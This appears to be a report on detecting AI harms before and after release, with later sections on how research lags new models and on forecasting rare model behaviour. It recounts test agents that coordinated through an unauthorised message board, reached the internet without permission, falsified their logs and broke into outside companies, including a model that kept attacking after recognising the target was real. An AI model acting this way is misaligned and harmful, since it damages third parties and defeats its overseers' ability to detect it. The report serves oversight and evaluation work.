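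The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running them through ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. Hugging Face, not knowing which model was responsible, had suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model with no restrictions, both of which would have been available to the public. A research prototype did most of the damage. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it, and the company never intended to release it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out that same month (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

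METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

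That document and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, date a series of earlier signs.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents during training | No reported response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw signs of this at about that time |
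| 27 June | Set off a security alert | On-call staff decided the test could continue |
| 4 to 5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Took the service offline and blocked some routes; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and rebuilt the message board | No reported response |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported response |
| 19 July | Set off another alert, inside OpenAI's own systems | Began an investigation and stopped the tests |
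| 20 July | | Linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

The public learned of the attack five days after it started, and learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible after ten, when the company announced its role on 21 July. OpenAI detected the attack nine days after it started and seven days after it ended. This matches Reuters' reporting, relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, that the company took about a week to notice.

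OpenAI took 55 days to recognise how serious the problem was, counting from 26 May, when the agents first accessed the internet without permission. The internal team saw the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled the outage on 5 July did not realise that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

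In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity, which is true only in a narrow sense. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. By then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and published the news. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, had asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies discovered the connection on 20 July, when they compared their findings. Hugging Face's investigators already had the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help.

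METR's findings come from three people who spent six days at OpenAI in total. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Their review did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's response, so the table above relies on the company's account. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost this way, except where it noted otherwise.

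METR found that the agents looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, which could delay detection. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had succeeded in places, though all the falsification it saw was on a small scale. Before the attack, METR had been collecting cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In the 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so ordinary monitoring could have caught every one. That is less reassuring after July, because developers who read transcripts to find out what happened need those transcripts to be accurate.

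### The breaches during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April.

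All three incidents happened during security exercises set up with Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines did have access, and the models attacked real systems.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four separate runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
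- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

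Anthropic was the first to recognise that its models had caused any of these incidents. It notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The closest thing to an outside detection was the removal of the malicious package by PyPI's automatic security checks, but a package registry has no particular reason to suspect an AI company's test.

In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real, but it carried on. The research model also concluded that its target was real, and it stopped. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, but three incidents under different conditions cannot establish that. Nobody acted on the models' written evidence until late July. Once Anthropic started looking, it found incidents up to sixteen weeks old in two days.

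However, the AI agents that Anthropic used to search the transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR. They included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The public learned of it on 9 September. By then Anthropic had widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

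### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, before any of the security alerts at OpenAI, one of its agents was involved in an incident with the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the incident in August, between 44 and 74 days later, and reported it to the government on 10 September, after at least ten more days. By then OpenAI was reviewing its models' past activity because of the Hugging Face attack, and it may have found the incident that way. Unless the government had noticed something itself, it did not know about the incident for 84 days.

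### Comparing the lags

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned | Detection lag | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | 6 to 8 months | Anthropic |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 6 to 11 weeks | Apparently OpenAI |

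The largest and noisiest attack came to light fastest. Its target had good monitoring and was willing to publish what it found. The quieter break-ins surfaced months later, and only because developers went back through old records. Hugging Face published its disclosure before OpenAI made the connection. Anthropic then began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and found its fourth case while preparing for METR. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, the Anthropic incidents might still be unknown.

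Like the discovery lags, these figures omit cases nobody has found, and the known cases come mostly from a few companies that chose to publish. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves, and two of its 44 cases came from companies that shared them anonymously. Many people can notice and report problems in a publicly released model, but before release outsiders usually see at most the damage, while the developer has the logs that would explain it.

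### Whether public release is still the important barrier

After the Hugging Face attack, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He argued that a capable, misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, will already do harm in training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training rather than just before release, when some testers now get only days with a model. Apollo sells evaluations, so Hobbhahn has an interest in more of them, but the events of July support much of his argument.

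The Anthropic incidents support him in a way he did not mention. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because its models had been told they were attacking a simulation. If that is right, a model that is not misaligned can still harm outsiders before its release, given a difficult task, some skill at hacking and a mistake in the test setup.

The number of users is decisive for harms that people commit with a model's help, and internal use involves a few staff rather than hundreds of millions of people. The flood of sexualised Grok images required many users who wanted to make them, and a model that could work out where a photo was taken would be no use to a stalker if only its developer's engineers could use it.

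Counting people works badly for harms that agents cause by themselves. In the July tests, OpenAI's staff launched tens of thousands of agents, which needed no malicious user to cause harm. The risk depended on how many agents were running, how long they kept trying, what they could connect to and whether anyone was watching. At that scale, incidents happen even if only a small share of runs go wrong. In Anthropic's first review, 6 of the 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500, and four of the six came from a single exercise.

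These rates cannot be applied to the public versions of the models, because in both companies' tests the models had tasks that called for hacking and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened, and OpenAI says that its production systems would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Both companies have an interest in making these claims, and neither claim has been tested on the same scale. But if they are right, a model can be more dangerous to outsiders while its developer is testing it than after it is released.

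A developer also has more control over a model it has not released. OpenAI shut down the prototype and its relatives within days of making the connection, and locked away their weights, the trained parameters needed to run them. Hobbhahn is right that harm can come before release, but release still matters because it gives millions of people access to a model and, if the weights are open, no one can withdraw it afterward.

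Earlier testing would not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had already shown the worrying behaviour in training in May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, when there were still two weeks to act. The people on call investigated the alert and let the test continue.

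## How far published research runs behind new models

Academic researchers usually test released models more carefully than ordinary users do, and they describe their methods so other people can check the results, but they are slower. Hobbyists were leading GPT-3 through sums step by step within months of its release, but nobody published careful measurements of the method until January 2022. A research team has to choose a model, run its tests, write them up and wait for reviewers, while companies keep releasing new models.

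*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far published research runs behind new models. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a scholarly index, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "GPT" or "Claude". A DeepSeek language model read the titles and abstracts and kept the 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The main fields were medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and papers outside these fields formed a separate group. The researchers classified a sample by hand to check the DeepSeek model's work.

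They then compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest model publicly available on the day of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one number because models tend to reach the top of any single benchmark within one to three years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but only the differences between scores are meaningful.

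### The size of the gap

Index scores were available for the models in 12,668 papers. In the median paper, the strongest model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available. Anthropic's improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 was smaller, at roughly three-quarters of that distance. About 17 per cent of the papers tested the best available model.

The gap grew by about 4 points a year while the best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in the papers improved roughly two-thirds as fast. The growth was uneven. The median gap was 12.6 points for papers published in 2023, many of which tested GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was already on sale. It fell to 2.2 points in 2024, presumably because researchers had moved to GPT-4 while it was still near the top of the index, then rose to 14 points for papers published from 2025 onwards.

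All these figures depend on knowing when each test took place, and most papers don't give a date. Gringras and Salahshoor got usable full text for 4,757 papers, and only 18.4 per cent stated a test date. The share was 28 per cent in medicine and 5 per cent in coding. For papers without a date, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release day if that was later. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and had a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

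| How the gap was calculated | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Undated tests placed 180 days before publication (the main result) | 10.45 |
| Undated tests placed on publication day | 14.84 |
| Undated tests placed 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state their test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" with no version taken to mean OpenAI's best model in ChatGPT at the time | 2.21 |

One explanation for the low figure among dated papers is that 180 days is too short. If the other papers' tests took place about a year before publication, their gap would almost match that of the dated papers. The dated papers may also be unrepresentative, because Gringras and Salahshoor could get the full text more often for papers from 2023 and 2024 than for later ones, and 2024 had the smallest gap. The audit cannot separate these explanations.

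Another weak point is that 1,897 papers gave their strongest model only as "ChatGPT", with no version, and the main result treats that as GPT-3.5. The full text of 189 of these papers named the model. Assuming GPT-3.5 had made the gap too large in 119 of them and had no effect in the other 70. Correcting those papers did not change the overall median, but they are only a tenth of the 1,897. The last row of the table uses the assumption most generous to the researchers, which is unlikely to be right for every paper.

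The median paper was behind the best available model under every assumption tested, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The first row gives the most complete estimate, and the fourth relies least on guesses about dates.

The audit gives only one figure in months, a median of 10.3 for the papers it included. Gringras and Salahshoor got it by using a rough substitute for the gap to check whether their search had missed papers that tested newer models. Dividing 10.45 points by 12.5 points a year gives a similar result, about 10 months. At the same rate, the 3.52 points of the dated papers come to a little over three months.

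Converting points into months gives only a rough estimate, because the best score rises in jumps and at a changing rate. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but only 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In 2026, it found that the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones, a delay of only four months. At that rate, 10.45 points would be a delay of about five months.

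### Old models, cheaper models and weak elicitation

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the gap into three parts. Each can lead a paper to report that a skill is absent when current models have it.

Published research can lag simply because it tests old models. In papers published in the third quarter of 2025, the strongest model tested was still most often GPT-4, released in March 2023. GPT-4o replaced it in the fourth quarter. A paper can be accurate about an old model and still mislead readers about what AI can do now. In Heelan's Linux kernel test, for example, o3 sometimes found a flaw that Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. A study of the older model alone would have correctly reported a failure, and readers might have assumed that o3 would fail too.

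Researchers also choose cheaper models when stronger ones are available. Companies often sell models in families, and a top reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model in the same family. In 4,014 papers, a stronger model from the same family was already available and had come out within 90 days of the one tested. The median difference between the two was 12.63 points.

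That number is less reliable than it looks. The audit counted only pairs in which the other model was stronger, so the difference had to be positive. About two-thirds of the pairs were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are exactly 90 days apart by the audit's dates. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days and lowers the median to 8.54. On a different index of model ability, the median difference was zero.

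A cheap model can fail at a task that a larger model in the same family can do, as the small versions of GPT-3 did when asked to reason step by step. Testing cheap models is still reasonable because many people use them, but that reason is weaker for hazardous skills, since someone planning an attack can pay for the stronger model. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to measure papers against the best affordable model as well as the best one overall, but lacked the historical prices.

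The third part is weak elicitation, which the 10.45 points don't include. Epoch's index uses a model's best result on each benchmark in any setting, so a paper that tested the world's best model with reasoning switched off and no tools would count as having no gap. But the same model can perform very differently under different prompts, as GPT-3 did on school arithmetic, and *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release.

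The audit could measure only whether papers described their set-up. Of the 524 papers with full text that tested a model that could reason, 21 per cent reported whether reasoning was on. Of the papers that tested a model that could use tools, under 6 per cent reported whether it had access to them. Papers that left out these details may still have used a good set-up, but readers cannot tell.

To show how much a set-up could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor built an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. They started with a score of 80.8 per cent and removed advantages in nine steps until it reached 9.9 per cent. The example multiplies the losses together, so nine independent handicaps that each left a model with 90 per cent of its performance would together leave it with 0.9^9, or 39 per cent. But only three of the nine steps came from results on that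 benchmark, and each of those also involved switching to an older model. The other six are estimates, and handicaps are rarely independent. The example shows how small losses can compound, but it does not measure how much weak elicitation lowers scores in a typical paper.

### Does the gap make papers wrong?

A paper can be correct even if the model it tested was far behind the best one. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so they can't say how many findings would change with a newer model or a better set-up. They also say that no paper they audited answered its own question wrongly.

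Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to be further behind than papers with positive ones, as would happen if researchers often reported that AI could not do something because they had tested an old model. Instead, papers with positive conclusions were further behind by 0.29 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The DeepSeek model's labels for positive and negative conclusions were a little less reliable than planned, which could hide a modest effect. Researchers may also choose tasks that suit the model they have. Still, the result counts against the idea that old models explain most of the negative findings in the literature.

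A more general problem is that papers often word their conclusions too broadly. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class from evidence about particular models, and the share has been rising. An Oxford University study of health advice was criticised for this in early 2026. According to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the study found that AI often gave wrong advice, but its participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT on to GPT-5.2. The criticism is partly fair, but the study blamed most of the errors on how people asked their questions, which a newer model would not necessarily fix.

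The audit also provides little direct evidence about hazards, because it covers medicine, law, education and similar fields, and nobody has done the same count for research on hacking or weapons. The gap varied widely even among the fields it covered, from about 3 points in scientific reasoning to 12.6 in education. Security researchers demonstrated new flaw-finding skills in o3 and GLM 5.3 within weeks of release, so research in their field may lag the best models by much less than education research does.

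### Medical research in calendar time

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured something closer to the discovery lag in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and could measure the time between the release of the newest model named and the paper's publication for 5,775 of them. The average rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026.

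Some of that rise was bound to happen, because a model family that gets no new versions becomes three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months. They moved to newer models, but this offset only 56 per cent of the ageing.

Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, were the furthest behind. The median trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI's help, tested a model released 21 months before publication. For preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, the median was 3 months. The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor found a similar split across all its fields, with a median gap of 2.9 points for preprints and 12.6 for journal articles.

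Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that randomised trials lag behind new models because of which models researchers choose, rather than how long trials take. About 62 per cent of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16 per cent of preprints. Among studies of families that developers were still updating, trials lagged no further behind than other research.

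This argument is weaker than it sounds, partly because the last comparison includes only 22 trials. More importantly, the comparison sets aside trials that were stuck with a discontinued model, which removes much of the delay it was supposed to detect. A trial that starts with a current model and takes two years may well finish after the developer has stopped updating that model, so being stuck with a discontinued model can be a result of slowness. Either way, they sensibly suggest that researchers specify the newest available model when they register a trial's protocol and then adapt, or design the trial so that the model can be replaced.

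### How much the delay matters for discovery

These averages describe the typical paper, but the discovery lag depends on the first paper to show a skill. If one paper shows a hazardous skill after three weeks, the lag is three weeks, even if ninety-nine other papers on the same model take a year and a half. Most of the papers in both studies also tested whether a known skill was good enough for a particular job, such as answering patients' questions, rather than looking for new skills. The 18 months in medicine is therefore a poor estimate of how long academics take to find something new, and the preprint figure of 3 months is probably closer.

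Even three months is slow compared with the day or so that users needed to start locating photos with o3. Months later, the researchers measured how often this worked, which no one could tell from viral posts.

The delay also matters more for negative findings than for positive ones. If a paper shows that a two-year-old model can do something dangerous, the finding is still useful because newer models can probably do it too, unless their developers have added safeguards. If the paper shows that the old model cannot do it, newer models may already have been able to when the paper appeared. A regulator who relies on published research is therefore more likely to underestimate what current models can do than to overestimate it.

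Readers could correct for much of this if papers reported exactly what was tested and when. In medicine, only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject outright any paper that omits the exact model, the kind of claim it makes about the model, or whether the model's reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. The test date appears only on their longer checklist, but a separate version of their rules makes omitting it grounds for rejection too, and they have not yet reconciled the two. Anyone trying to work out when a skill first appeared would need the date as much as the model's name.

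## Estimating what small tests miss

A company about to release a model cannot wait for users or academics to find what its testers missed. It needs to know what the model will do over billions of queries, but it has test results from only thousands or perhaps millions. Simple arithmetic on those results gives part of the answer.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 queries on average. If testers send it 1,000 queries, the chance that they see a dangerous answer is 1 − 0.99999^1,000, or about 1 per cent, so even competent testers would probably miss the problem. With 100,000 queries, the chance is still only about 63 per cent. After release, at a million queries a day, the model would give about ten dangerous answers a day.

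The same arithmetic shows how much a clean set of tests is worth. If each query has a probability p of producing the behaviour, the probability that n queries all fail to produce it is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

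p ≈ 3/n

After n clean tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Highest rate they leave open | Dangerous answers a day at that rate, with a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | About one every three days |

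The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that testers draw them at random from the queries users will send, and that testers would recognise the behaviour if they saw it. Fifty rewordings of one question are not fifty independent tests. Red-teamers deliberately choose unusually hostile queries, so their clean results are better evidence about attackers than about ordinary users.

The model must also behave the same way in tests as in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from each kind of standard evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. A model that can tell them apart this well may still behave the same way in both, but testers can't assume it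 will.

### Tester hours and user hours

Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Suppose the total was 5,000 hours, and that 100 million people each use a new model for six minutes in its first week. Together they use it for 10 million hours, 2,000 times the testers' total. At a steady rate, they would reach 5,000 hours in about five minutes.

This comparison exaggerates the public's advantage in finding jailbreaks, because the testers were all attacking the model and most users would be doing ordinary tasks such as writing emails. If one user in 10,000 spent an hour trying to get past the safeguards, the public would put in 10,000 hours, only twice the testers' total. If one in 100,000 did, the public would put in a fifth of the testers' total. An expert's hour is probably also more productive than an amateur's, although a large group of amateurs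 will try a wider range of attacks.

The full 10 million hours are more relevant to skills that people can come across in ordinary use. For example, someone who uploads a holiday photo to ask about a building may learn that the model can identify the street.

### Less time to test

OpenAI evaluated GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they got days with a new model shortly before its release, instead of the weeks they used to get. Their figures are not directly comparable with the six months, which covered OpenAI's own evaluation.

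Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that connection has a cap on queries. If the cap allowed ten queries a minute around the clock, five days would yield 72,000 queries. If none of them revealed a dangerous skill, the skill could still appear in as many as 1 in 24,000 queries. Six months under the same cap would yield about 2.6 million queries and lower that limit to roughly 1 in 860,000.

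Some tests are too expensive to run in large numbers. A customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a harder security test from serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, where he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. If a model failed to exploit any of them, its true success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as 14 per cent.

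Testers also have little power to demand more. Companies give access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with them.

### Forecasting the worst query

The rule of three uses only whether the model misbehaved in each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic, presents a method that uses how close the model came to misbehaving.

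The method is based on each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query gets the behaviour being tested for. Heelan's first question to o3 about the Linux kernel got the right answer in 8 of 100 runs, so its elicitation probability was about 8 per cent. Two jailbreak prompts may both fail on the first try, and so get the same result in a pass-or-fail test, even though one would succeed once in 50 tries and the other once in a billion.

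Testers can estimate the probability by sending the query many times and counting, but this is slow when the probability is very low. They can calculate the probability of one exact sentence faster. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the chance that the model would write exactly that sentence, even if the chance is one in a million. This takes a single pass through the model, but it requires access to the probabilities.

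The more queries people send, the more dangerous the worst one tends to be. Jones and colleagues write Q(n) for the level of danger that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of n queries. A developer that has tested 1,000 queries can measure Q(100) and Q(1,000) but wants to know Q(100,000).

**Turning probabilities into scores.** The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

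s = −ln(−ln p)

The inner part, −ln p, is large when p is tiny and falls to zero as p approaches 1. The outer part lets the score take any value, and a higher score still means a more dangerous query.

**Fitting a line.** Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, shows that the highest values in large samples tend towards one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the shape called a Gumbel distribution. If so, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above s falls in a straight line once s is high enough:

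ln(share above s) = as + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores. The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a least-squares line through the ten highest scores from the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, these ten range roughly from the top 1 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent.

**Extending the line.** By definition, the share of queries above the score Q(n) is 1/n. Putting that into the equation gives

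ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Since ln(1/n) is the same as −ln n, rearranging gives

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The published version of the last formula has ln n − b instead of ln n + b, which does not follow from the line before it. This is almost certainly a misprint, because forecasts that used it would have been very wrong, as an example shows.

Suppose the worst of 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. If the scores lie on a straight line, every further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds again.

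| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Its elicitation probability | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million | −2.63 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | About 0.2% | −1.81 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | About 1.7% | −1.41 |

The line through the two measured scores has a slope a of about −5.7 and a constant b of about −19.5. With the plus sign, the formula gives back the one-in-a-million probability at 100 queries that was used to fit the line, whereas the misprinted minus sign gives 99 per cent.

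According to the forecast, 100,000 queries are likely to include one that gets the dangerous answer about once in 60 tries. If the model answers every query once, the less dangerous queries add to the risk, and adding up the probabilities along the same line gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one dangerous answer. An ordinary test that took one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would have had only about one chance in 6,000 of finding a dangerous answer.

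The example also shows how sensitive the forecast is to a single query. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had a probability of one in 20,000 instead, the forecast at 100,000 would fall from 1.7 to 0.6 per cent, and if it were one in 5,000, the forecast would rise to 3.9 per cent. Fitting the line through ten scores makes it less dependent on any one of them, but ten is still a small number.

### How accurate the forecasts were

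Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. After removing queries that already contained the key word, the researchers measured how likely four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both) were to give the information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

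The baseline was a log-normal model, which estimates the extremes by fitting a bell curve to all the test scores. Its estimates rely on typical queries, whereas the Gumbel method uses only the ten worst.

The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten on average, and an error of 2 means a factor of 100.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
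|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Probability for the worst prompt, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72 per cent of forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true figure. Forecasts improved with larger tests. When forecasting from 100 test queries to 10,000 later ones, the Gumbel method did slightly worse than the baseline.

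The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst query 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline.

The last two rows come from a different experiment. The researchers had Claude write about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave these to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with questions that offered two choices, one of which had the model seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The errors for the worst prompt are small partly because the probability of the bad choice was often already substantial during testing. In the more useful cases, where no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge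 that answers to made-up multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the chance that a model would write one particular sentence, usually one naming an ingredient or a method. A model can give the same information in many other words, and a single sentence is far from a working recipe. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained the key word. The method's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst one in testing gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of about 3. This is the best evidence that the method works on realistic answers, but it took at least a million answers for each set of queries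 and covered only one small model.

The forecasts can also help red-teamers decide how to spend a fixed budget. Jones and colleagues compared having an expensive model write a few attacks with having a cheap one write many. Their forecasts picked the better option 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

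### The limits of the forecast

No experiment tested a forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in queries, because that would mean generating millions or billions of them. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extending the line six powers of ten beyond the data, twice as far as anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they are optimistic in saying that a forecast for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. They also found that the method tends to overestimate, and that the overestimates grow with the length of the forecast.

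The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source. But attackers change their approach when something fails, and ordinary users try new things when a better model comes out. If none of the test queries for GPT-3 had asked it to reason step by step, the developer could not have used the ten highest scores to predict what happened when people did ask. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts. They suggest taking queries from earlier use or a small public trial, and updating the forecast after release as real queries come in.

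Several groups built on this work in 2026. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used the measured risks of some harmful requests to forecast the highest risk among the others, and found the forecasts reliable. But its 7,725 queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and it split them at random, so the test and forecast sets mostly contained the same requests in different words. The forecast set was also only a little over twice the size of the test set.

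*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates for single rare events, which could replace the rougher ones used for the line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to AI agents and trains them so that their results on a few new tasks better predict their worst case over many. Better forecasts would help a developer decide whether to release an agent, although its failures could still be severe.

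### Why new discoveries get more expensive

These forecasts deal with one behaviour at a time. Software testing offers evidence about how many more problems people find as they search harder.

Fuzzing finds bugs by running a program on enormous numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines let a fuzzer find the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug in a fixed amount of time required multiplying the number of machines by a constant factor. If that factor were two, the next bug would need twice as many machines and the one after that four times as many.

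The cause is that the bugs vary widely in rarity, with a few turning up constantly and a great many almost never. Suppose a program has 32 bugs, and random inputs trigger the first one half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A thousand inputs will find about 10 of the bugs, a million about 20, and a billion about 30, so each thousandfold increase in inputs adds about ten bugs.

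If hazardous skills in AI models follow a similar pattern, a company that doubles its test team should expect to find only slightly more of them. Users, who may send a million times as many queries as the testers, would keep finding new ones at a slow but steady rate for a long time. Once someone shows that a skill exists, others can reproduce it with little effort.

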